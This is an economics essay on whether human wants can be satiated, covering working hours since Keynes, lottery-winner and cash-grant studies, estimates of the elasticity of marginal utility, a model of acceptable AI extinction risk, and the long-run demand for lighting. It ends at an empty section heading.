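People have to give up time to earn money, whereas they give up nothing by naming an ideal sum in a survey. If a modest income bought all the goods people wanted, they should work less as their pay rises, until they work only long enough to pay for those goods. Keynes expected something like this in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He forecast that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough. He thought people would want even that much work mainly because they would not be content without any.

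Incomes have grown as Keynes predicted. Since 1930, average income per person, adjusted for inflation, has risen about fivefold in Britain and more than sixfold in the United States. But the average working week is still about 32 hours in Britain and 34 in American private-sector jobs. If output per hour stayed the same, Americans could work the 15 hours a week he predicted and still have nearly three times the average income of 1930.

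Keynes predicted a much faster fall in working hours than the one he had seen. The average full-time week in the United States fell by about a third between 1830 and 1930, from 69 hours to 47. To reach 15 hours by 2030, it would have had to fall by another two-thirds. Weekly hours also don't measure all the leisure people have gained, because people now start work later in life and spend more years in retirement.

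### How higher pay affects hours

Suppose someone earns $20 an hour for a 40-hour week, and their wage doubles. They can now earn the same $800 in 20 hours. Because they are richer, they may prefer more free time to more goods, which is the income effect. But each hour off now costs them $40 instead of $20, which gives them a reason to work more. This is the substitution effect. Whether their hours rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger.

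The isoelastic utility function shows what this has to do with satiation. If a person works h hours at wage w and spends everything they earn, their consumption is wh. One more hour of work buys w of goods, and each unit of goods is worth (wh)^(−ε), so the hour brings a gain of

w × (wh)^(−ε) = w^(1−ε) × h^(−ε).

When ε is 1, the wage cancels out, so a raise doesn't change hours. When ε is above 1, a higher wage makes an extra hour of work worth less, so people work less. A person satiated at a fixed level of consumption would cut their hours even more, halving them each time their wage doubled.

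Actual hours have fallen much more slowly than that. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) found that hours fall by a little less than 0.5 percent a year across countries and over the long run, for a total decline of about half over 150 years. If productivity grows by 2 percent a year, people work about 15 percent less and consume about 70 percent more each time productivity doubles. At that pace, the 47-hour week of 1930 would shrink to 15 hours in the 2170s.

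Boppart and Krusell show that unchanging preferences can produce this steady decline if the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect. Nobody in their model runs out of wants. In the simple formula above, falling hours imply that ε is greater than 1, so the utility of consumption has an upper bound even though more consumption always adds utility.

The United States since the Second World War is an exception, because hours there show no lasting fall. Many economists have therefore used preferences under which hours stay constant as wages grow. Boppart and Krusell consider this a mistake, since the American experience is unusual historically and internationally. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017), in a presentation with the same title, add that comparisons between countries support the view that hours fall as productivity rises.

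The disagreement matters because constant hours correspond to ε = 1, where utility has no upper bound. But the trend in hours is weak evidence on whether utility is bounded. Taxes, pension rules and the entry of women into paid work all affect hours, and a small error in the trend could change whether ε exceeds 1. The formula also assumes that more free time does not change how much people value goods. If people need leisure to enjoy what they buy, hours could fall for that reason too.

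### Other explanations for long hours

People may also work long hours because their employers do not let them choose. Someone who would gladly take a fifth less pay for a four-day week may be offered only a five-day job. *Because Work Time Is Life Time* reports interviews with people who worked more than they wanted. Every interviewee gave more than one reason, and the demands of the job always interacted with something about the person. A banking specialist, for example, had created much of her own workload because she found the topics interesting and would hate to have nothing to do.

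People who enjoy their work may keep working even if they have all the goods they want, so long hours do not prove that they have unmet wants. New products can also keep people working by creating new wants. Competition for rank can keep them working too, because people who cut their hours fall behind those who don't.

People may also keep earning without asking whether they have enough. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2013) tested this in a laboratory and called the behaviour overearning. For five minutes, participants could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with unpleasant noise to earn chocolates. They then had five minutes to eat the chocolates and could not take any away. Participants who could earn chocolates at a high rate collected nearly eleven on average and ate about four. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people tend to work until they feel tired rather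 than until they have enough.

The experiment is useful because the limit on what people could use was clear, which it almost never is with money. This also makes the experiment hard to apply to real careers, because someone with more money than they can spend this year can save it, give it away or buy something different, whereas the extra chocolates were worthless. Five minutes is also too short for people to learn from their mistake. The study shows that people sometimes work for things that are of no use to them, but we cannot infer from it how much of the working week this explains.

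### Lottery winners in Sweden

A lottery prize makes someone richer but leaves their hourly wage unchanged, so any change in how much they work reflects the income effect alone. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) used official records of about 200,000 working-age players in three Swedish lotteries.

People who buy more tickets win more on average, and they may differ from other players in how much they want to work. Cesarini and colleagues therefore compared only players whose prizes differed by chance. One of the lotteries gave prizes to holders of a type of savings account. In its December 1990 draw, one comparison group was the 1,509 people who each won exactly one prize of a kind that did not depend on their balance. Only luck determined how much each of them won. About half of all Swedes held such an account in the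 late 1980s, so these players were less unusual than people who regularly buy lottery tickets.

Winners earned about 1.1 kronor less per year before tax for every 100 kronor they won. The fall began almost immediately and lasted more than ten years. It was 1.3 kronor when spouses' earnings were included. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced a winner's annual earnings by roughly 5.5 percent of the average. It also cut the working week by 1.3 hours and made winners about 2 percentage points less likely to be in work.

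The average winner was nearly 49, about 16 years from the usual retirement age. A prize of a million kronor was almost seven times the annual after-tax income that Cesarini and colleagues assumed for this winner, and it raised lifetime resources by 21 percent. The winner earned about 5,800 kronor less each year after tax. If this continued until retirement, it would add up to about 94,000 kronor, less than a tenth of the prize. The winner worked 1.3 fewer hours a week, which over 16 years would come to about six months of full-time work.

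The Swedish winners used about nine-tenths of their prizes for something other than working less, such as spending more, saving for old age or giving money away. A person who wanted only a fixed amount of consumption would instead have cut their after-tax earnings by a krona for every krona won, until they stopped working altogether.

Fixed schedules do not seem to explain why winners changed their working lives so little. If hours were hard to reduce, winners of small prizes would keep theirs the same, while winners of large prizes would cut theirs substantially. But the reduction per krona was no greater for large prizes and, if anything, was smaller. Winners also cut their hours without becoming more likely to change employer or occupation. Part-time work is common in the country studied, so schedules could matter more elsewhere.

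### Lottery winners in the United States

American winners reduced their work more. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) used tax records of about 90,000 people aged 21 to 64 who had won at least $30,000 in a state lottery. They compared changes in winners' earnings with changes in the earnings of people who won in later years, because they could not see who had entered the same draw. The two groups' earnings had followed similar paths before the first group won, which makes the comparison credible.

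American households that won earned about $2.30 less per year for each $100 of prize money left after tax. The fall in Sweden was about 40 percent smaller on a comparable measure. To interpret the American figure, Golosov and colleagues assumed that winners spread their prize evenly over the rest of their lives. Each $100 then provides about $4.50 a year, and winners' yearly earnings fall by about half that amount. The table shows how households at different incomes used each extra dollar a year.

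| Income before winning | Fall in earnings | Fall in tax on earnings | Rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 31 cents | 4 cents | 73 cents |
| Second quarter | 52 cents | 7 cents | 55 cents |
| Third quarter | 59 cents | 13 cents | 54 cents |
| Highest quarter | 67 cents | 17 cents | 50 cents |

The fall in earnings and the rise in consumption add up to more than a dollar because people who earn less also pay less tax. Golosov and colleagues calculated consumption from winners' earnings, taxes and prize money rather than observing it directly. They got similar results when they estimated saving from investment income instead of assuming that winners spread the money evenly.

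Richer households gave up more earnings and consumed less of each extra dollar. This pattern need not mean that they were approaching satiation, because an hour off also costs a high earner more. If two winners earn $20 and $60 an hour and each works one hour less, the second gives up three times as much pay. Winners in the lowest quarter were more than twice as likely as those in the highest quarter to stop working for each $100,000 won. Even the richest quarter spent half of each extra dollar on consumption, so they evidently still wanted more goods, though this group includes people with incomes well below those of the very rich.

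The estimated response depends heavily on how researchers measure it. An earlier study of lottery players in Massachusetts found that winners gave up only 11 cents of earnings for each extra dollar a year. It counted prizes before tax, left out spouses' earnings and assumed a 10 percent interest rate, which makes a prize seem to provide a much larger yearly income. When Golosov and colleagues made the same choices with their own data, their estimate fell from 52 cents to 13.

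Very large prizes reduced earnings by less than $1 a year for each $100 won, compared with more than $5.50 for prizes between $30,000 and $300,000. Golosov and colleagues point out that earnings cannot fall below zero. Someone who has stopped working cannot work any less, however large the prize, so the lower figure is not evidence that people with very large prizes were more attached to their jobs.

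The American results also help explain why hours can stay constant as a country grows richer. A substantial income effect means that people want more free time when they have more money, but if wages also rise, the higher pay for each hour can cancel out the incentive to work less. Unlike a lottery prize, growth can also make everyone richer without moving anyone up in rank.

### Grants of $10,000

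Lottery winners buy more, but their purchases don't show whether they benefit. Several experiments have therefore given money to randomly chosen people and measured how they felt. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) describes the one with the widest range of incomes, in which 200 people in seven countries each received $10,000 from anonymous donors. Three of the countries were poorer (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) and four were rich (Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States). *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* (Pinker) reports that another 100 people received nothing and that both groups answered surveys for up to six months.

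Recipients became happier than the comparison group. The gain was three times as large in the poorer countries as in the richer ones. Within the same country, people who earned $10,000 a year gained twice as much as those who earned $100,000. Chance decided who received the money, so differences in health or temperament cannot explain the recipients' gain, as they might in an ordinary survey. But incomes were not assigned at random, so people who earned $100,000 may have gained less for reasons other than being richer.

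Basic Income Today's *Small study suggests money can buy happiness* reports that recipients with household incomes above $123,000 showed no noticeable gain. This does not establish a satiation point, because with only 300 participants, the gain probably becomes too small to detect long before it disappears. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, describe the gain as falling in a straight line with the logarithm of income. If it halves between $10,000 and $100,000, the line reaches zero at $1 million. Any downward-sloping straight line reaches zero eventually, so this is not evidence that the real gain does.

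The gain in well-being fell more slowly with income than surveys of rich and poor people suggest. If well-being rose with the logarithm of income, an extra $10,000 in a year would raise it about seven times as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000. In the experiment, it rose only twice as much. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact ratio, and people may also enjoy the surprise of an unexpected gift, however rich they are.

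Kaiser and Oswald raise a problem that randomisation does not solve. Dwyer and Dunn measured reported happiness, which depends on both how people felt and how they used the scale. Suppose $10,000 improved everyone's feelings equally, but people were reluctant to give scores near the top. Richer people, who started with higher scores, would then report smaller gains. Kaiser and Oswald suspect that gains in actual happiness do shrink with income, but nobody yet knows how closely reported happiness follows actual happiness.

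### Gains that faded

A windfall might also make people happier only until they get used to it. OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran a trial of larger payments over a longer period. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024) reports that the families' average income was less than $30,000 a year when the trial started.

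Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that the larger payments raised well-being in the first year, but it then returned to the comparison group's level. Karoub (2024), in *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs*, reports that stress and mental health also improved for only one year, and that physical health did not improve. Recipients worked somewhat less and spent more, mainly on services and non-durable goods. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of their jobs.

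The recipients were poor by American standards and used the money to buy more, so they were not satiated in any ordinary sense. In *escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, a member of the research team suggests they may have got used to their higher incomes, but stresses that there could be many other explanations. Recipients may have started to judge their lives by a stricter standard, or worried about the payments ending. Prices also rose quickly during the trial, which reduced what $1,000 could buy.

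The trial was also too small to rule out the modest lasting gain that survey comparisons would predict. The payments raised household income by about 40 percent. In Killingsworth's phone data, people whose incomes differ by that much differ in experienced well-being by about 0.04 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, chance could easily produce a gap that large. The trial does suggest that any lasting gain is smaller than the first-year gain.

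The benefits of cash grants do not always fade. In a German trial of monthly payments, the improvements in mental health and well-being stayed roughly constant while the payments continued, and persisted for up to 18 months after the last one.

Trials in poorer countries have also found benefits after more than a few months. In *Paying for Happiness*, Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018) studied 3,365 very poor households in Malawi, about half of them in villages randomly chosen to receive regular payments. After about a year of payments, the heads of recipient households were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future. The researchers tested whether greater consumption, more reliable access to food or greater hope explained the gain, but none did so on its own. *Does Money Buy Happiness?* reports a similar trial in 90 communities in rural Zambia, where payments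 to women in poor households increased the share who said they were happy by 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

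## Estimates of how fast extra money loses value

In the $10,000 experiment, people on low incomes gained more from the money than people on high incomes. Economists usually use one number, the elasticity of marginal utility (ε), to describe how fast the gain shrinks as income rises. Governments use it to decide how much more a dollar should count when it goes to a poor household, and how much less when it goes to future generations, who will probably be richer. It also bears on whether wants have a limit, because under the isoelastic formula, utility has a ceiling if and only if ε is above 1.

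Most estimates are above 1. Economists obtain them by five main methods, each of which depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

### Saving, insurance and food

A household that saves spends less now so that it can spend more later. If extra money loses value quickly, the household gains little from spending much more next year than this year, so even a high interest rate will not lead it to wait. In the standard model, consumption growth rises by 1/ε percentage points when the interest rate rises by one point. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, found that consumption growth in Britain between 1975 and 2011 rose by about 0.63 points for each point of interest, which implies an ε of about 1.6.

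The model assumes that households can borrow and save freely at the going interest rate, and that last year's spending does not affect how much they enjoy this year's. Both assumptions fail for someone who has reached their credit limit and is used to spending a lot. A small measurement error can also change ε greatly, because ε is one divided by the measured response. A response of 0.1 makes ε 10, but an error that turns the response into −0.1 makes ε −10. The economists Acland and Greenberg collected such estimates for a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) and found that 14 percent were negative and 26 percent were above 5.

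Insurance purchases show how much people will pay to avoid a loss. Premiums exceed expected claims, so people who insure everything lose money on average. In the model Groom and Maddison used, the share of wealth people leave uninsured equals the insurer's mark-up over claims divided by ε. If premiums exceed claims by 50 percent, people with ε = 1 leave half their wealth uninsured and people with ε = 2 leave a quarter.

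This method gives an ε of 2.2 for Britain, assuming that people know their risks and weigh them correctly. Groom and Maddison could not observe how much wealth people insured, so they inferred it from total claims by assuming that the chance of a claim stays the same from year to year. They had only about ten observations.

The third method compares how income and prices affect the demand for a good such as food. When a household's income rises by 1 percent, a pound becomes ε percent less valuable to it. This affects its food purchases much as an ε percent cut in the price of food would. In British data for 1964 to 2010, a 1 percent rise in income raised food purchases by 0.39 percent. A 1 percent price cut raised them by only 0.11 percent, after adjustment for cheaper food also making people better off. The rise in income therefore raised food purchases by as much as a price cut of more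 than 3 percent would, and the full model gives an estimate of 3.6 for ε.

The comparison works only if people's enjoyment of food does not depend on what else they own or buy. Groom and Maddison tested this assumption and could not reject it. But their estimate is too imprecise to be much use, because its margin of error runs from below zero to almost 8. They also warn that the method tends to produce believable values, between 1 and 3, even when the assumption is false.

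### Income-tax schedules

Researchers can also infer ε from tax rates by assuming that governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If utility is logarithmic, losing a given percentage of income costs everyone equally, so a flat-rate tax achieves this. If money loses value faster than that, the rich have to pay a larger percentage. The formula is

ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate).

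For someone who pays 20 percent of their income in tax, and 30 percent on the last pound they earn, the estimate is ln(0.7)/ln(0.8), or about 1.6.

Groom and Maddison applied the formula to British taxpayers between 2000 and 2010 and found an ε of 1.5. But governments also set tax rates to raise revenue, preserve the incentive to work and win votes. Any progressive tax has a marginal rate above its average rate, so the formula always gives an ε above 1, whatever the government's reasons. A progressive tax is therefore not evidence that utility has a ceiling.

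The method is even less informative about the rich. Once someone pays the top rate on nearly all their income, their average and marginal rates are almost equal, and the formula gives a value close to 1. This probably explains why the estimate fell to 1.3 when Groom and Maddison gave a small group of very high earners as much weight as a large group of ordinary ones.

### Life-satisfaction surveys

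Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, estimated ε from six surveys of happiness or life satisfaction that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. For each survey, they found the value of ε between 0 and 3 that best explained how reported happiness or life satisfaction rose with income, after adjusting for age, education, marital status and work. The best overall value was 1.26, with a 95 percent interval of 1.16 to 1.37. The six separate estimates all fell between 1.19 and 1.34, even though the surveys used different questions and covered different countries.

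The method assumes that each step on the scale represents the same gain in well-being. Layard and colleagues checked this with surveys that interviewed the same people every year. People who gave high ratings showed less unexplained variation in their ratings from year to year. If everyone's well-being actually fluctuates by the same amount, each step near the top of the scale must represent a larger change than a step lower down. Correcting for this lowered ε only slightly, to 1.24. However, satisfied people may have steadier lives, in which case the scale needs no correction.

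Layard and colleagues included only people aged 30 to 55. They also excluded the 5 percent with the highest incomes for their circumstances and the 5 percent with the lowest, because many of those figures were probably errors or reflected an unusual year. These exclusions make the estimate more reliable for ordinary incomes but of little use for the rich. Estimates also depend on the data and model used. Germain's later estimates from national surveys were higher, at 1.8 for Germany and 1.6 for the United Kingdom.

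### The combined estimates

Groom and Maddison combined their own results with the British figure from Layard and colleagues to get an ε of 1.5. The methods agree less than their claim of broad agreement suggests. The combined figure weights estimates by precision, so the estimate from recent tax rates gets about 85 percent of the weight. That estimate is precise because tax schedules follow fixed rules, but its precision does not make the assumption of equal sacrifice any more likely to be true. Without the tax estimate, the combined figure is 1.6, with an interval of about 1.4 to 1.8. The insurance and life-satisfaction estimates, 2.2 and 1.3, are further apart than chance would easily explain.

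A much larger meta-analysis by Acland and Greenberg pools 1,711 estimates from 158 studies of the United States and the United Kingdom, and gives a mean of 1.61 with a 95 percent interval of 1.18 to 2.05. They gave more weight to precise studies and kept those with many estimates from dominating the result.

Most of the 1,711 estimates come from the saving method, so that method's weaknesses affect the mean. The interval shows how uncertain the mean is only if the studies' shared assumptions hold. Studies published since 2000 average 1.1, compared with 1.9 for older ones. Acland and Greenberg found that this difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for method and country, and recommend 1.61 for general use. But the difference between 1.1 and 1.9 matters a great deal for the question of a ceiling.

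The table shows why. It gives the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains after income has doubled ten times (a 1,024-fold rise), assuming ε is constant at all incomes.

| Estimate | ε | Rise in income that closes half the gap | Gap left after a 1,024-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acland and Greenberg, studies since 2000 | 1.1 | 1,024-fold | 50% |
| Acland and Greenberg, lower limit | 1.18 | 47-fold | 29% |
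| Layard and colleagues | 1.26 | 14-fold | 16% |
| Groom and Maddison | 1.5 | 4-fold | 3% |
| Acland and Greenberg, mean | 1.61 | 3-fold | 1.5% |
| Acland and Greenberg, upper limit | 2.05 | 2-fold | 0.07% |

At the mean estimate, someone whose income rose from $50,000 to $51 million a year would get almost all the utility that money could bring them. They would still lack more than a quarter of it at the lower limit. Both values are within the margin of error, so even if utility has a ceiling, we cannot tell from these data whether a very rich person is close to it.

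### The disagreement with the linear-log pattern

Killingsworth's phone reports follow the linear-log pattern, which corresponds to ε = 1. Utility has a ceiling only when ε is above 1, so this pattern implies no ceiling, while an ε of 1.26 implies one. Over ordinary incomes, however, the two curves look much alike.

If ε is 1.26, each doubling of income adds about 16 percent less than the one before. Going from $25,000 to $200,000 takes three doublings, and if the first adds 1 unit, the next two add 0.84 and 0.70. If ε is 1, all three add 1. If income kept doubling forever, the total gain would approach about 6 units with ε at 1.26, but would grow without limit with ε at 1. Layard and colleagues also found that happiness rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and that the slight extra curve showed up only when they tested for it.

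Some of the disagreement may be real. With ε = 1.26, doubling income should raise well-being about a quarter less at $150,000 than at $50,000, but Killingsworth found nearly identical slopes above and below $80,000. He mainly measured feelings in the moment, whereas most of the surveys Layard and colleagues used measured life satisfaction. Estimates from saving and insurance reflect how much people expect money to matter to them, and people may feel differently once they have it.

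### Incomes beyond the data

Whether utility has a ceiling depends on what happens as income rises indefinitely, but every estimate covers a limited range of incomes. Acland writes in *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (Equitable Growth, 2025) that academics know little about marginal utility at incomes outside the range of roughly $14,000 to $140,000, after tax and adjusted for household size. About 85 percent of American households are in that range.

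Suppose ε is 1.61 from $14,000 to $140,000. If it stays at 1.61 above $140,000, utility has a ceiling. If it falls to 1 instead, utility grows without limit and passes that ceiling at about $720,000. The two curves are identical over the range Acland describes, so we can't use data from that range to tell which is right. The value of ε could also rise at high incomes, which would put the rich closer to a ceiling than the table suggests.

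Acland has little trust in the formula at extreme incomes. With an ε of 1.61, a dollar should count about five and a half times as much for a household on $44,250 as for one on $128,000. Acland and Greenberg thought this was reasonable, since the poorer household may not be able to afford enough food. But the same formula makes a dollar count more than 1,600 times as much at $5,000 as at $500,000, so they recommend limits on the weights. Acland keeps the weights between one-fifth and five times the weight at the middle income.

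Under the lower limit, a dollar counts the same for everyone above $140,000. Taken literally, this means that marginal utility stops falling there and total utility grows without bound. Acland calls the limits arbitrary and uses them to keep the weights easy to defend. He does not claim that people's utility actually behaves this way.

### Whether choices can measure well-being

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that people's choices between gambles show how much better one amount of money is than another only if we make a further assumption. This objection applies even to ordinary incomes.

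If a person's choices between gambles fit ε = 2 exactly, the utility function −1/c, where c is consumption, predicts all of them. That function has a ceiling, but the person's well-being might rise with the logarithm of c, which has no ceiling. They may refuse gambles because they dislike risk itself, not because extra money would do little for them. Their choices can't reveal which function describes their well-being, because they like each gamble exactly as much as some sure amount, and both functions rank sure amounts in the same order.

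The philosopher John Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid the problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to well-being itself. Someone who turns down a fair bet on money must then expect to lose more well-being than they would gain. The assumption may be a sensible way to define well-being, but we cannot confirm it by observing more choices.

Hammitt makes similar points about the other methods. People may save because they like steady spending for its own sake. Tax rates may reflect a belief that helping the badly off matters more, even when they gain no more well-being than others would. Survey estimates rely on the assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way, with equal steps. He concludes that governments have to use judgement to choose the weights, although evidence can inform that judgement.

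Acland and Greenberg see weighting as a technical correction to the way economists measure welfare, and they accept the standard models because policy analysis already relies on them. That is a reasonable basis for consistent policy, but it does not answer Hammitt's objection. Better support for their view is that methods with different sources of bias mostly give values of ε between 1 and 2. A dislike of risk, for example, would distort the insurance estimate but not the life-satisfaction one. However, the life-satisfaction method, the only one based on people's own reports of their well-being, gives one of the lowest values, and its British estimate does not quite rule out ε = 1.

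### Extinction risk and economic growth

Small differences in ε matter a great deal when the stakes are large, as in Jones's model of artificial intelligence, where each year of rapid growth carries a risk of extinction. In a second version of the model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the technology. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. For this version, Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

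The table gives his results for three values of ε and adds what his formula implies for the estimates of 1.26 and 1.61. The last two columns assume an even more beneficial technology, which delivers infinite consumption at once in the first column, and 10 percent growth and half the death rate in the second.

| ε | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
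| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.26 | 17% | 31% | 40% |
| 1.61 | 8% | 13% | 32% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% |

As in the first version, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is about one in three when utility is nearly logarithmic, and far lower when ε is 2 or 3. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) summarizes the published model's limit as 2 percent or less for both values, which is lower than the original working paper's figure for ε = 2. At Acland and Greenberg's mean estimate of 1.61, the limit is about 8 percent, much lower than with logarithmic utility but higher than Jones's summary suggests.

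If ε is 1 or lower, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values above 1. Like Menger's argument about the St. Petersburg game, this objection is a reason to want utility to be bounded, but it isn't evidence that people's utility is bounded.

The model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents future generations from existing. At every value of ε, they would accept less risk than the table shows.

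### More years of life

A lower death rate changes the results because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. Hall and Jones used the same reasoning to explain the growth of health spending. They projected that, as people grow richer and want more years of life, health's optimal share of American spending would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of the century.

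In Jones's example with ε = 2, infinite consumption makes each year of life only a sixth better. If people do not discount the future, doubling their lifespan doubles their total utility. A technology that will either double everyone's lifespan or kill everyone is then worthwhile on average as long as the chance of extinction is below 50 percent. In the table, the acceptable risk is lower because people discount later years, but it is still 27 percent at ε = 3, compared with 2 percent when the technology brings only growth.

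So someone can be close to satiated with consumption and still have a great deal to gain from living longer. Extra money helps them only as far as it can buy longer life, and it may not buy much for people who already have the best available treatment.

The theory also predicts that if ε is 1 or more, the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death should rise by a larger percentage than their income. Acland and Greenberg mention a meta-analysis that found payments rising by only about 0.6 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. At that rate, someone who consumed twice as much as the average American would value a year of life at about 4.5 times their own consumption, compared with 6 times for the average person. In Jones's model, ε would then be only about 0.4, and utility would have no ceiling.

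Acland and Greenberg set this result aside because it conflicts with most other estimates, and because they think the underlying model is too simple to capture how people feel about death. They may be right, but Jones's limits on extinction risk depend on the same kind of model. Anyone who uses those limits to argue for caution needs another explanation for the low figure.

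## Demand for light and energy as people grow richer

Estimates of ε describe what people gain from money in general, while artificial light shows what happens to a single want as it becomes cheap to satisfy. The price of light has fallen several thousandfold, and researchers can measure light from any source in lumen-hours. A wax candle gives off about 13 lumens and a 60-watt incandescent bulb about 700.

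### Two centuries of lighting in Britain

In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) reconstructed the price and use of light from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity, and from the efficiency of the lamps. The table gives their figures per person per year, with money in year-2000 pounds. The last two columns are calculated from the other columns and the paper's figures for average income.

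| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours used | Spending on light | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £14,500 | 1,300 | £19 | 0.9% |
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3,100,000 | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13,000,000 | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800, the average person used as much light each day as one candle gives in about a quarter of an hour. In 2000, the average person used as much as two 60-watt bulbs give when lit day and night, including the light in streets and workplaces, a rise of about 12,000-fold. An earlier study, *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimated a 6,500-fold rise, so the quantities are uncertain.

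Fouquet and Pearson also estimated how much people's use of light changed with income and price. Before the 1840s, people used about 7 percent more light when their income rose 10 percent. For the same rise in income, they used about 35 percent more in the 1890s and only about 3 percent more by 2000. The response to price peaked in the 1860s, when people used 17 percent more light if its price fell 10 percent. By 2000, they used about 6 percent more for the same fall in price.

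Their explanation is that a little light only helped people finish their chores, while better light let them work, study and socialise at night. Gas brought better light to the middle classes from the 1840s, and kerosene brought it to poorer households from the 1860s. Once evening activities were part of ordinary life, people had less use for more light. Fouquet (2016), in *Lessons from energy history for climate policy*, describes a similar rise and fall in how strongly British demand for energy services in general responded to income.

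The estimated responses are less reliable than the table. Incomes rose while prices fell, which makes the two effects hard to separate. For the years from about 1850 to 1870, the method implied that people used much less light as they grew richer, and Fouquet and Pearson left those results out. They accept that the pattern in their estimates could be an artefact of their method, but the raw figures show it too. If light use had risen in proportion to income and to the fall in price, it would have grown almost 60-fold in the nineteenth century, when it actually grew about 230-fold, and about 500-fold in the twentieth, when it actually grew about 50-fold.

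In 2000, Britons still used more light when they became richer or light became cheaper, so they were not satiated with it. But they spent part of what they saved from cheaper light on other things.

### A constant share of income

Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008) seem to contradict this in *The World's Appetite for Light*. They found no evidence of saturation, even in rich countries. They combined estimates from three centuries and six continents and found that people spend about 0.72 percent of national income per head on light, whatever its price. If that share never changes, people use twice as much light each time the price halves.

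The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Tsao and colleagues took their British figures from Fouquet and Pearson's earlier work. Their data cover such a wide range that the people who used the most light used about 230,000 times as much as those who used the least. On a graph with that range, the share of income spent on light can vary several-fold and still look constant. Calculated from their figures, the British share fell from about 2.1 percent in 1900 to 0.3 percent in 2000. Tsao and colleagues also tested whether the share declines as countries grow richer, and could not rule out a decline.

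Looking at the whole period also hides the change. If the share spent on light had stayed constant, British light use would have risen about 31,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, but it actually rose 12,000-fold. The prediction is only moderately wrong because light use grew faster than predicted in the nineteenth century and slower in the twentieth. A constant share is therefore a useful rough rule for comparing very different societies, but it cannot show whether people in one rich country are approaching saturation.

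A comparison with the United States suggests that Britons had not reached a general human limit on demand for light. Tsao and colleagues estimate that in 2001 Americans paid about the same price for light as Britons and had incomes about 40 percent higher, but used three times as much light.

Tsao and colleagues also considered where demand for light might reach a limit. The light a person uses depends on how many hours it is on, how brightly it shines and how large an area it covers. Hours are close to their maximum, because people need darkness to sleep. Brightness could rise further, since modern homes and offices have about 500 lumens per square metre, compared with about 5,000 outdoors on an overcast day and 30,000 in bright sun. People might therefore choose ten or more times as much light as they have now if it cost almost nothing.

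### The effect of LEDs

The two studies imply different electricity savings from LED lighting. In *Lighting Technologies, Costs & Energy Demand*, Tsao, Saunders and colleagues (2010) imagined a world in 2030 in which LEDs produced about three times as much light per unit of electricity as a mainly fluorescent system. If people spent a constant share of income on light, they would use three times as much light and save no electricity. If they responded to price as Britons did in 2000, by Fouquet and Pearson's estimate, they would use about twice as much light and a third less electricity.

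When energy efficiency improves, people often respond by using more, which offsets some or all of the expected energy savings. Economists call this the rebound effect. Fouquet and Pearson cite a review that put it at 5 to 20 percent of the expected savings for household lighting, and a study of poor rural households in India that put it at 50 to 200 percent. Above 100 percent, people with better lamps use more energy than before. These estimates suggest that people with little light have a much stronger desire for more than people who already have plenty.

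In Sandia National Laboratories' *Cheaper light may encourage more use*, Tsao says there may be little reason to expect people to respond differently to LEDs than to earlier lighting. Evidence since then is mixed. A satellite study described by the trade publication Inside Lighting (2021) found that light at night was levelling off in Europe, declining slightly in North America and increasing elsewhere. But the satellites missed some LED light, so Europe and North America may have become brighter. Inside Lighting (2026) reports from newer satellite maps that European countries dimmed their lights within months when energy costs rose, while China and India had the largest increases in light.

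Satellites mostly detect outdoor lighting, which local authorities and businesses often control, so these results are weak evidence of what people want at home. Britain has not yet provided much of a test either, because the price of light there seems to have fallen little since 2000. Our World in Data's *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* puts the 2023 price at £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2000 money, only slightly below Fouquet and Pearson's figure for 2000. The two figures come from different versions of the data, but if they are comparable, more expensive electricity probably offset much of the gain from better lamps.

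### Engel curves

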